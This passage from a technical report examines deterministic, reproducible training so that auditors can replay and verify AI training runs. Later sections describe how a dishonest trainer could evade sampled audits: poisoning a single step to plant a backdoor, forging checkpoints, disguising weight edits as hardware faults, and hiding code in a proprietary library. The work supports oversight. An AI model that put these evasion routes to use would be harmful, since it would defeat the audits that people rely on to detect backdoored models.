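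These modes do not necessarily cover kernels written for a particular model. AMD's software includes such kernels for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model. Two groups of them still gave varying results in the backward pass with every deterministic setting on. Each of the other groups gave matching runs of an eight-layer version of the model when AMD switched it on alone. AMD did not systematically test combinations, so its recipe for reproducible runs turns all of these kernels off. The replacement attention stores a score for every pair of tokens, which takes so much memory that it works only on short texts. AMD calls the resulting setup "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". To check whether runs matched, AMD compared only the printed losses, which can agree for several steps after the weights have begun to differ.

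### A rerun that matched at 30% of positions

In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated text with a language model on a GH200, an Nvidia chip that combines a GPU with a CPU. When they repeated the computation in the same process, they got identical bits at only 30% of positions in the text. The average difference was about two thirds as large as the effect of switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Turning on PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help here either.

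Lu and colleagues traced the problem to the attention kernel in cuDNN, a closed-source Nvidia library. PyTorch can compute attention with several interchangeable kernels, known as backends. After the researchers disabled the cuDNN backend, every position matched, even between separate machines, and generation was no slower.

According to PyTorch's documentation, this should not have happened, because cuDNN's forward pass is deterministic and strict deterministic mode disables this backend anyway. The researchers may have used the `warn_only` option, which leaves the backend on, or the documentation may be wrong for their versions. A trainer can find such problems with little compute before the main run by running a few hundred steps twice, on different machines, and comparing hashes of the full training state.

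### How DeepSeek made its kernels deterministic

DeepSeek built determinism into its own software for a much larger model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 32 trillion tokens or more. The engineers wanted kernels that were both deterministic and batch-invariant. Batch invariance means that the result for a token does not depend on its position in the batch or on the batch's other contents.

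**Matrix multiplication.** Nvidia's cuBLAS library is not batch-invariant, so DeepSeek replaced it with its own library, DeepGEMM. In most cases DeepSeek also gave up the split sums that normally speed up small batches. It reports that, with other optimisations, its version is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases. One operation has only 24 output columns and needs split sums to run fast. For that operation, one kernel stores each partial total separately and a second kernel adds the totals in a fixed order.

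An H100 GPU has 132 multiprocessors, which are groups of cores. During generation, DeepSeek's main attention kernel gives each multiprocessor one whole sequence. With 140 sequences, the GPU processes 132 at once and then the last eight, while the other 124 multiprocessors sit idle. A second kernel therefore splits each leftover sequence across several multiprocessors. DeepSeek designed it to add numbers in the same order as the main kernel, so both kernels produce the same bits for a given sequence.

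DeepSeek avoided atomic additions in the attention backward pass by giving each multiprocessor its own buffer and summing the buffers afterwards in a fixed order. This takes some extra memory.

DeepSeek's kernel compiler also disables approximate arithmetic by default. To combine certain gradients across GPUs, the engineers replaced the usual ring or tree with a direct exchange, after which each GPU adds its share in 32-bit precision. They did this for accuracy, but it also makes it easier to keep the order of addition the same in every run. Before the exchange, the software randomly rounds these gradients up or down to 16 bits, so an exact replay also needs the same random numbers.

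*DeepSeek-V4* gives no figures for the overhead, describing it as "minimal" for the kernels as a whole and "negligible" for attention during generation. DeepSeek wanted determinism to help engineers find hardware and software faults and trace the cause of sudden jumps in the loss. It wanted batch invariance so that pretraining, post-training and generation would agree bit for bit. Outsiders gain little assurance from this because they cannot replay the run without the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

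### Measured costs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured the overhead of deterministic training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, which proposes a way to prove facts about secret training runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs in one machine, choosing deterministic versions of individual kernels instead of PyTorch's general setting for determinism.

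| Sequence length (tokens) | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all the extra time came from the backward pass of attention. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and communication between the GPUs added almost nothing. The overhead rises with sequence length because attention compares pairs of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention but only doubles that of most other operations. Extrapolating the same percentages from one small model on one machine, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that determinism would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

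They also found that deterministic communication could cut bandwidth by 64% or 89%. These figures are much larger than 8.2% because they describe one operation under a different way of dividing the work. In the 7-billion-parameter test, the GPUs split the model's storage between them. They gathered weights from each other when needed, which only requires copying, and added up their gradients with a method that was already deterministic at nearly full speed.

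Very large models often also use tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix multiplication among the GPUs in a machine. The GPUs then add up their partial results in every layer. Nvidia's fast method for this sum was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. Of the two deterministic alternatives, a tree reduced bandwidth by 64% and a restricted ring reduced it by 89%.

Losing bandwidth lengthens a step only in proportion to the time the GPUs spend waiting for data. Suppose waiting takes 5% of a step. With 64% less bandwidth, the wait is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as long, which adds about 9% to the step. With 89% less, it adds about 40%. If the GPUs can calculate while the data travels, the added time may be close to zero.

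Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did not measure a full training step with tensor parallelism. They estimate in one place that the tree could add 6–10%, but elsewhere they expect the effect to be small because communication and calculation overlap. They propose a special kernel for the sum, which should be feasible because the connections between the eight GPUs and the size of their messages never change. Sums between two machines were deterministic by default at every size they tested, so the difficulty seems confined to the fast links inside a machine.

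### Faster deterministic attention

Attention accounts for most of the slowdown from determinism, so engineers have concentrated on it. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, could be 37.9% slower than the ordinary one. Multiprocessors must add their contributions in a fixed order, so one that finishes early has to wait.

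Their method, DASH, reduces the waiting by changing the order of the work. Suppose four multiprocessors (MP) each contribute to four parts of the gradient, A to D:

```
         everyone starts at A    staggered start
MP 0:    A  B  C  D              A  B  C  D
MP 1:    A  B  C  D              B  C  D  A
MP 2:    A  B  C  D              C  D  A  B
MP 3:    A  B  C  D              D  A  B  C
```

On the left, all four multiprocessors finish their contribution to A at the same time and have to wait their turn to add it. On the right, they always work on different parts, so none of them has to wait. The order of addition is still fixed, because A always receives contributions from MP 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

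In most language models a token attends only to earlier tokens, which leaves some multiprocessors with much less work than others. DASH therefore pairs the longest jobs with the shortest. Let n be the number of multiprocessors, m the number of attention heads (copies of the attention calculation that run side by side), c the time to compute one piece and r the time to add it to the total. Qiang and colleagues' simplified model gives these running times:

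FlashAttention-3: m·n·(c + r) + (n − 1)·r

DASH: m·(n + 1)·(c + r) / 2

For large n, DASH should take about half as long, but the best measured speed-up on H800 GPUs was 1.28 times. If that speed-up applied to the worst case, deterministic attention would still be about 20% slower than ordinary attention.

Other work reduces the slowdown from fixing the order of additions elsewhere. Yang and colleagues changed a kernel compiler so that sums always follow the same balanced tree, and 19 of the 27 kernels they tested ran within 10% of their unrestricted speed. They also built a tool that checks whether two compiled kernels will give the same bits. An autotuner can use it to search for the fastest kernel among those that agree, so a trainer would not have to give up autotuning altogether.

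Opinions differ on whether this overhead is acceptable in production. AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and advises switching it off afterwards. Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly train deterministically as standard practice. An auditor needs the trainer to have used deterministic mode throughout the run, since nobody can make a finished run deterministic.

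### Restarts, replaced machines and experts

A run that lasts for months will stop and restart many times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list what a trainer has to record so that someone can replay the run from a checkpoint. The list includes the optimizer values, data position, random numbers, kernels, the order of the kernels' additions, and the number formats. If the software repeats its timing tests after a restart, for example, it may choose other kernels, and the run will no longer match the record.

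Checkpoints must also keep full precision. If a weight is 1.001 in the optimizer's 32-bit copy and the trainer saves it in bfloat16, it rounds to 1, and the run resumes with a slightly different model. From that point on, the resumed run will not match an uninterrupted one.

Replacing a broken GPU with another of the same type should not change the results. Cankaya got matching results from different cards and found that minor firmware differences did not affect them. Continuing with fewer GPUs can change the results because the software groups the sums differently. The trainer then has to log the step at which the layout changed, and the auditor has to make the same change at that step. The log should also cover manual decisions, such as going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some data after the loss jumped.

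Recovering from a crash also tests whether a run is deterministic, with no extra training steps. If a run fails at step 10,250 and resumes from step 10,000, the cluster computes 250 steps twice. In a deterministic run, both versions should have the same hashes.

In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the two have entirely different weights. Deterministic kernels prevent this by giving the router the same scores every time. DeepSeek-V4's first few layers avoid the problem by using a fixed hash of the token to pick the experts.

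The order of tokens can also vary between runs in the backward pass, because several GPUs may write to the same buffer at once and take whichever slot is free. DeepSeek's engineers fixed the token order in advance and gave each sending GPU a separate buffer. AMD's example scripts for mixture-of-experts models instead turn deterministic mode off, because it disables the fast kernels they need.

### Hardware that silently computes wrong values

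A faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. In an ordinary run, engineers can easily mistake a small error of this kind for rounding noise. If the software really is deterministic, they can repeat the step on another GPU of the same type, and any difference means one of the two miscalculated. Repeating it on a third GPU shows which one. Repeating the step on the original GPU is less reliable, since a permanent fault may produce the same wrong number again.

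An auditor who replays a step that contained a hardware error will get a mismatch, just as if someone had edited the weights. A dishonest trainer could therefore pass off an edit as a hardware error. Even a small mismatch could be a harmful edit, since Microsoft planted a hidden trigger by changing fewer than ten neurons. The trainer can avoid the dispute by replaying a sample of steps on spare GPUs during the run and, after a mismatch, going back to the last state that a replay confirmed. If the trainer notices the error only after the run ends, the auditor can check every other step but has to treat that one as unexplained.

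### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The run therefore creates its training data as it goes. That data can depend on the software that generates the answers, on which answers finish first and, for agents, on web pages and outside tools. A trainer can either make all of this deterministic or record it.

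Recording the generated tokens is simple and takes little space. At four bytes per token, a billion tokens fill four gigabytes. The trainer also has to save the scores, the replies from outside tools, the model version that produced each answer, and the training batch that included each answer. An auditor can then replay the training steps without generating the answers again.

But an attacker could add handwritten examples to the recorded answers and label them as the model's own. To detect this, an auditor has to regenerate a sample of the answers and compare them with the recorded ones. Given Cankaya's results, ordinary generation software usually allows an exact comparison on the same hardware and software if the trainer also recorded the batch size, which adds one number per forward pass. If the software picked tokens at random, the auditor also needs the random seed.

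Results from outside tools are harder to check. If an agent searched the web during training, the same search may return different pages a month later, so the auditor has to trust the trainer's saved copy unless the website or tool provider signed its reply.

Trainers also have their own reason to make generation deterministic. Reinforcement learning usually uses two programs, a fast one that generates answers and another that updates the weights. The update depends on the ratio between the probabilities the two programs assign to each token. That ratio should be exactly 1 when both use the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so the training signal is slightly wrong.

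*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the two agree exactly. Popular generation programs such as SGLang and vLLM already have deterministic modes, but these use one conservative kernel for each operation. SGLang's took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that results change because the software picks different kernels for different batches. DETENT analyses the code that makes this choice and holds constant the few values through which the batch can influence it, six of them for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

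They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems for 100 steps. With the ordinary software, the two programs agreed bit for bit on between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens. With DETENT, they agreed on every token at every step, and generation took 3% longer per token.

In a second test, the average reward during ordinary training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's score on a mathematics competition dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With DETENT, the reward reached 0.843. The whole process took 1.18 times as long per token, with most of the time spent on training. A trainer might well accept the slowdown for the stability alone, and an auditor would also benefit.

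DETENT could also repeat answers that involved random choices. In tests on three models, all 512 seeded answers stayed identical when the researchers changed the other requests in the batch, though throughput was 8–16% lower than normal. SGLang's own deterministic mode failed this test whenever another request in the batch used a different method of picking tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the developers' earlier checks of that mode, in which they varied the batch size, mixed short prompts with long ones, and used prompts that began with the same text.

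Exact agreement holds only for one model, one set of machines and one choice of fixed values. The best values also depend on the workload, and in one case values tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long on long documents. Xin and colleagues have not yet tested DETENT on agent training, where long texts and tool calls make replay hardest.

A trainer can also assemble a reproducible setup from existing software. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains how to combine vLLM's deterministic generation with Megatron-LM's deterministic mode, and includes an example for a half-billion-parameter model. Users first have to uninstall FlashAttention-3.

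## Repeating a run exactly on different hardware

An auditor who needs the same type of GPU as the trainer has to rent or buy one, and the manufacturer may stop selling it while people are still using the model. The auditor can't rely on ordinary software to reproduce the run exactly on a different type of GPU. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA does not guarantee that any routine in its cuDNN library will produce identical bits on different chip designs.

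Repeating a run on another maker's chip also guards against faults and implants in the trainer's hardware and bugs in its maker's software. Yang and colleagues found one such bug in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, while working out how it adds numbers.

Researchers have tried two main approaches. One corrects the slight differences between chips' results as they arise. The other makes every chip do exactly the same arithmetic.

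### Recording close rounding decisions

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues used the fact that different GPUs usually disagree only in the last few digits of a result. In their method, the trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most disagreements, but not those where a result lies almost halfway between two rounded values. Here is an example with decimal numbers rounded to three digits:

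```
                     trainer's GPU      auditor's GPU
typical result       2.33702 → 2.34     2.33699 → 2.34
almost halfway       2.34501 → 2.35     2.34499 → 2.34
```

The trainer records that it rounded the second result up. The auditor reads this record and also rounds 2.34499 up to 2.35, so its run still matches the trainer's.

If the auditor copied every rounding decision, some results would not match the trainer's. Suppose the trainer gets 2.33999 and rounds it up to 2.34, while the auditor gets 2.34001. If the auditor also rounded up, the result would be 2.35. The trainer therefore records a direction only for results near the halfway point between two rounded values and marks all others "ignore". How near they must be depends on how much two GPUs can differ, which the researchers measured for each type of layer.

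They tested the method on the same two small models that, without it, ended with different weights on different GPUs. They trained the image classifier from scratch on 50,000 small images and fine-tuned the language model, GPT-2, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The final weights matched for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti). Keeping the records made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and using them made auditing take 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

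Storage is a bigger obstacle. The trainer stores an entry for every intermediate value. After compression, these entries took 96 MB per training step for the image classifier and 20 MB for GPT-2. The auditor needed only about 25 of the entries per step for the classifier and 21 for GPT-2, but nobody could predict which ones. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so training even a model that small on 400 billion tokens would need about 16 petabytes of records. Rounding more coarsely made the corrections unnecessary in both tests, but it slowed training and might not work for other models or GPUs.

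The records also give a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find results that the auditor would accept whether they were rounded up or down, and choose the more useful direction. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because the trainer still has to follow the declared recipe. But a tiny difference in rounding can lead to a different model, so the trainer could try many combinations of rounding choices and keep the model it likes best, much as it could with random seeds. The researchers left this question open, along with training on more than one GPU.

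### One order and one convention for every operation

Gensyn's approach needs no such records. Its RepOps library is designed to return the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The company introduced RepOps in *Verde* (2025), which describes a system for settling disputes between computers that report different results. Donaghy and colleagues describe the library's rules.

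RepOps adds the terms of every sum in one fixed order. A GPU can still compute many sums in parallel, because multiplying two matrices can involve millions of separate sums. According to Gensyn's documentation, the kernels adjust how many sums they compute together to suit each GPU, but always divide an individual sum in the same way.

When RepOps multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it always rounds after each step, even on chips with a faster fused instruction that rounds only once. It also replaces numbers very close to zero with zero on every chip, to match the least capable hardware, Apple's GPUs.

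RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The thousandth number is therefore the same on any chip, whether a program generates a thousand numbers or a million.

For exponentials and similar functions, RepOps returns the representable number closest to the true answer instead of using each chip's own approximation. Even division can cause trouble. To divide by six, an ordinary processor divides directly, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of one sixth. With three significant digits, the results for 3 ÷ 6 differ:

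```
direct division:                 3 / 6     = 0.500
multiplying by the reciprocal:   3 × 0.167 = 0.501
```

Gensyn's training software and its auditing software both use the second method.

For much of OPEN-1B's arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the result. The model's linear layers, which perform most of the computation, multiply 8-bit integers (int8) and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition involves no rounding, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products. Gensyn uses a similar method, with 64-bit integers, to add up one of the gradients in attention.

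The 48 GPUs also combine their gradients in a fixed order. The eight GPUs in each machine add theirs in numerical order, and the machines then combine their totals in pairs. An auditor with a single device can process each GPU's share in turn and add the results in the same order.

### The problem of the GPU's matrix circuits

The matrix circuits that give GPUs most of their speed, called tensor cores on NVIDIA chips, are the hardest part to reproduce, because their makers do not document exactly how they round. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) criticises *Verde*, which fixes the order of addition, for assuming that all chips round alike, which is not true for low-precision floating-point numbers. OPEN-1B's integer layers avoid the problem.

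Another solution is to avoid the GPU's matrix circuits and use its ordinary cores, whose rounding follows a published standard. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this for text generation in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The linear layers gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases, while NVIDIA's own matrix library did not do so in any of them. Unlike RepOps, their kernels round once per multiply-and-add, but either rule works if every machine follows it.

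Cooper and colleagues also had to hold the choice of kernel constant. Running the same autotuning search on the three GPUs produced the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes, and repeating the search on one GPU changed one of that GPU's results. Their method does not cover attention or training.

A third solution is to emulate the original hardware in software. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, which reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU but is about ten times slower. The trainer could then keep using fast hardware, and only the auditor would need to run the slower calculations.

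Yang and colleagues imitated cuBLAS, the software that controls the circuits. They studied its behaviour to work out the order in which it adds numbers, then wrote their own kernels in Triton, an open programming language for GPUs. The results matched cuBLAS on every test on three recent NVIDIA chips, apart from cases affected by the bug the team had found. An auditor could use kernels like these to replace a closed library with readable code. But the kernels still rely on NVIDIA's matrix circuits, so they do not help an auditor who has another maker's chip. The team's method for enforcing a fixed order in the Triton compiler has the same limitation, because it controls how the software groups additions but not how the circuits round.

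RepDL is the closest alternative to RepOps. It also combines a fixed order of operations with correct rounding. Microsoft publishes RepDL's source code, so an auditor can inspect it more easily than RepOps, but RepOps has been used in a much larger training run. In their comparison of existing systems, Rhyner and colleagues list only partial support or evidence for RepDL producing the same results on different hardware, and they list no measurement of its speed.

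### What OPEN-1B cost

Training OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. Actual training took 27.8 of those days and ran at only about 5% of the GPUs' theoretical speed.

To measure the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues built the same model in ordinary PyTorch using bfloat16. They also tested RepOps in bfloat16, although the actual run used 8-bit integers for most of its arithmetic. The table gives each version's speed in tokens per second, without hashing.

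| | Ordinary PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine (8 GPUs) | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| Slowdown | | 12.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Six machines (48 GPUs) | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |
| Slowdown | | 8.8 times | 5.2 times |

The slowdown is smaller with six machines mostly because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a faster network, the slowdown would probably be closer to the one-machine figures. The int8 column also makes RepOps look better than a like-for-like test would, because it compares 8-bit arithmetic with PyTorch's slower 16-bit arithmetic. Nobody has reported how fast ordinary 8-bit training of this model would be.

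Hashing the training state added about six seconds to every step, or 21% of the running time on six machines. With hashing included, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the run would have taken about four days.

The model also predicts text less well than its PyTorch counterpart. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher, which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. The two versions used the same data in the same order but differed in both number format and software. The 8-bit format is the likelier cause, because the fixed order of addition only changes the rounding slightly.

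OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo's developers trained it on ten times as much text. Donaghy and colleagues say they used less text partly because reproducible training was slow.

The 8-bit format caused trouble during development too. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so the software must set the spacing between them. At first the model learned this spacing during training. After about 2,000 steps the spacing had drifted so far that gradients in the first part of the network exceeded 1,000, compared with about 0.13 for the whole model in a typical step of the final run. The team fixed this by recalculating the spacing from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the step time. Returning to 16-bit arithmetic would have added about 70%.

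### Which costs could disappear

Some of this slowdown comes from unfinished engineering. On six machines, a training step took about 4.2 seconds in PyTorch, 21.7 seconds in RepOps and 27.9 seconds in RepOps with hashing. The software copies the training state from the GPUs to the main processor before hashing it, and Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of the six seconds that hashing adds by doing it on the GPUs.

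Adding gradients across the six machines took another 2.6 seconds. The pairing method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. In a separate test, it took 1.6 times as long as NVIDIA's ordinary method with four machines and 3.5 times as long with six. A different cluster size or a better method would make this step faster.

Without hashing and the addition across machines, a step would still take about 19 seconds, over four times as long as in PyTorch. Part of this slowdown is inherent in the approach, because every chip has to follow rules that all the others can follow, even if it has a faster method of its own. For ordinary floating-point numbers, this usually means giving up the matrix circuits. But integer multiplication is exact on any chip, so the 8-bit layers don't need to be slow for this reason. Faster kernels could probably recover much of that time, though Donaghy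 and colleagues do not give a detailed breakdown.

Rhyner and colleagues have since shown that training can match across makers at a much lower cost. Their CertiSum software uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which groups of 32 numbers share a scale. Each number can take only 15 values, such as 0.5, 1.5 and 6. Measured in a small enough unit, every product of two such numbers is a whole number. The 32-bit format in which GPUs add the products represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. To multiply two rows of numbers, a and b, and add the products, a GPU therefore needs no rounding if

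|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴

In that case every order of addition gives the same bits, so CertiSum can use the fast matrix circuits and keep their result. Checking each sum in full would take too long, so CertiSum first tries a quick upper bound, such as the total size of the numbers in one row multiplied by the largest number in the other. If the bound is below 2²⁴, the result is exact. If not, CertiSum tries tighter bounds and, if those fail too, recalculates the sum exactly.

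In the researchers' test on web text, 99.2% of the sums met the condition. For attention and most weight gradients, however, CertiSum skips the check and uses slower exact kernels, which do 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using one GPU and then four from each maker. All the runs produced bit-for-bit identical losses, final weights and optimizer values. With the makers' own software, the AMD and NVIDIA losses differed from the first step onward, by up to 13% on web text and 20% on computer code. In another test, on AMD GPUs only, they changed the number of GPUs or the division of work four times during a run, and the results still matched those from a single GPU.

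With larger inputs, CertiSum took 11.8–60.5% longer per step than a version of the same 4-bit software without exact sums, but it still ran at 1 to 1.24 times the speed of ordinary 16-bit training. This suggests that most of OPEN-1B's slowdown is avoidable, at least on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic. However, the speed tests used at most four GPUs, all made by AMD. Steps were also 16–22% slower on code than on web text because the exact kernels had to do more computation. 200 steps are too few to show how good a model would be after a long run in this format.

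### Whether outsiders can check RepOps

Training on one chip and auditing on another removes the need to trust a single chip maker, but both runs still use RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. Gensyn also uses RepOps in REE, a tool for running finished models. REE's scripts are open source, but they download proprietary components from Gensyn's servers. An auditor therefore cannot read the source code of the operations or compile them independently.

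Gensyn wrote RepOps and also trained OPEN-1B, so the auditor depends on software supplied by the trainer. If RepOps contained hidden code that altered the gradients whenever a certain phrase appeared in the data, the cluster and the auditor's laptop would both make the alteration, and their hashes would match. Ken Thompson's compiler attack works in much the same way and has a similar remedy. To detect hidden code in RepOps, someone else has to write a second version of the library and check that it gives the same bits.

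No such version of RepOps appears to exist. Writing one would require a precise description of every operation, and Gensyn's published descriptions partly conflict. Donaghy and colleagues write that RepOps multiplies and adds in two separate steps, but the company's documentation describes a single fused instruction. The two descriptions may refer to different releases, but a programmer who followed the wrong one would get different bits.

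An outsider could instead work out RepOps' rules by studying its output, as Yang and colleagues did with cuBLAS, and then write a slow but readable version. A library based on exact sums would be easier to copy because the second version could add the numbers in any order and get the same answer. The two versions would still have to agree on when to round and how to calculate everything else.

RepOps' results also change between releases. In REE, version 0.6.0 changed the results of one normalization kernel, 0.7.0 changed how some kernels handle tiny numbers and negative zero, and 0.8.0 changed some attention results for texts longer than 256 tokens. Gensyn recommends checking old results with the version that produced them. It also says in its notes on the last two releases that more operations now match on Apple chips and ordinary processors, which implies that some did not match before.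 Outsiders cannot repair or rebuild RepOps, so anyone auditing OPEN-1B in ten years would need a saved copy of the right version and a machine that can still run it.

The published evidence that OPEN-1B can be reproduced on other hardware is also limited. Gensyn has released software that lets anyone try to repeat a step on their own machine, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of GPUs. The check it does report was done on the original cluster. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team compared the hashes of steps that were computed twice. This is good evidence of determinism, but not that different chips would produce the same results.

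An auditor can partly test the library by running a single operation on random numbers and comparing the output with that of a simple program they wrote themselves. This would catch a kernel that is wrong on ordinary inputs, but would probably miss one that gives wrong results only when a rare trigger appears.

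## Auditing a run by replaying parts of it

Training OPEN-1B kept 48 GPUs busy for four weeks, and few auditors could afford to repeat all of it. If replays match the original run exactly and the trainer publishes a record of every step, auditors can divide the work, each replaying a few steps and comparing the results with the record.

### How the record links the steps

Each training step begins with the state in which the previous step ended. Write Sₜ for the full training state after step t. The trainer publishes hashes of the states and batches:

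```
step 1:   H(S0), H(batch 1)  →  H(S1)
step 2:   H(S1), H(batch 2)  →  H(S2)
step 3:   H(S2), H(batch 3)  →  H(S3)
```

Anyone can check, without a GPU, that each line of the record starts with the hash that ends the previous line and that the last hash matches the released model. If both are true, any undeclared change must be inside one of the steps. Suppose the trainer edits the weights between steps 2 and 3. If the record still gives the original weights as the result of step 2, replaying step 3 from those weights won't produce the recorded result. If the record gives the edited weights instead, replaying step 2 won't produce them.

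In the second case, only step 2 is false, and an auditor who starts from the edited weights will miss the edit, as with any altered checkpoint. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) show this danger in *REPLAYAUDIT* with a 20-step test. They forged the update at step 7 and saved the full state every five steps. An early version of their checking software accepted forged evidence for steps 8 and 10. The later version replayed the run from the state saved after step 5 and rejected both.

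Xia and colleagues also tested what happens when the record is incomplete. Without a fingerprint of the original model, a dishonest trainer could start from a different one. Without batch hashes, the trainer could use undeclared data, and without hashes of the saved states, the trainer could forge a state.

The trainer must publish the record before learning which steps the auditor will replay. Otherwise the trainer could compute those steps honestly and cheat on the others.

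### Replaying one OPEN-1B step on one device

For most of the OPEN-1B run, each of the 48 GPUs processed 24 windows of text per step, in six portions of four. An auditor's device does the work of each GPU in turn:

1. It loads the training state from before the step.
2. It computes the gradients for GPU 0's six portions and adds them up. It then does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to the running total, and averages the total for the first machine.
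3. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six results in the same pairs as the cluster did:

```
((M0 + M1) + (M2 + M3)) + (M4 + M5)
```

4. It averages the result, scales the gradient down if it is too large, updates the weights and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

The software combines the machines' results as soon as it can and moves any that are waiting to disk, so the device never has to hold all six in memory. The replay must also follow the run's rule for sudden jumps by skipping five updates whenever the gradient's size exceeds 5. Donaghy and colleagues report that this happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737.

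Without hashing, the training software processed about 5,260 tokens per second per GPU on a single machine. At that speed, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step of 4.7 million tokens and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. A laptop would be much slower. Donaghy and colleagues therefore plan to divide the run's 80,957 steps among many volunteers, each of whom would certify a few.

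A full training state is about 16 GB, so keeping one for every step would have required 1.3 petabytes. Gensyn released a checkpoint for every hundredth step instead. To check step 41,050, a volunteer can start from the checkpoint at step 41,000 and replay 50 steps. Alternatively, another volunteer can supply the state from just before step 41,050, which the first can check against the published hash. The simplest way to share the work is to divide it into about 810 blocks of 100 steps, each of which would take one H100 about a day.

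Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps volunteers have certified so far, and no other published count appears to exist.

The volunteers may be dishonest or careless. If someone wrongly reports a mismatch, others can repeat the step and show that it matches. But if someone certifies a step without replaying it, nobody has a reason to look at it again. Giving each step to several randomly chosen volunteers would reduce this risk and make it harder for a dishonest trainer to volunteer and end up checking the step they want to hide.

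### The chance of finding a false step

An auditor who replays only some of the steps may miss the false ones. Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and k steps are false. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The auditor therefore finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Chance of detection if the auditor checks 1% of steps | Chance of detection if the auditor checks 10% of steps |
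|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats to save money, because even small savings require faking many steps. A company that skipped 1% of a run as long as OPEN-1B's would save only about 1% of its computing costs, and an auditor who checked 1% of the steps would almost certainly catch it.

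An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need to falsify only one training step. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. At 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about 5% of one OPEN-1B step. The trainer could record the hash of the declared batch, train on a poisoned batch instead, and carry out every other step honestly. An auditor who checked 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching the substitution, and would have to check 99% of them to have a 99% chance.

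Souly and colleagues mixed their poisoned documents randomly into the training data, so their experiment does not establish that the attack would work if the documents were concentrated in a single step. One update can change the weights only by a limited amount, and later training on clean text might weaken the effect. But a dishonest trainer can instead record any weights as the result of the false step. If those weights came from a long secret training run, the auditor might notice a large jump between two checkpoints. A small edit, such as Microsoft's change to fewer than ten neurons, would be much harder to spot.

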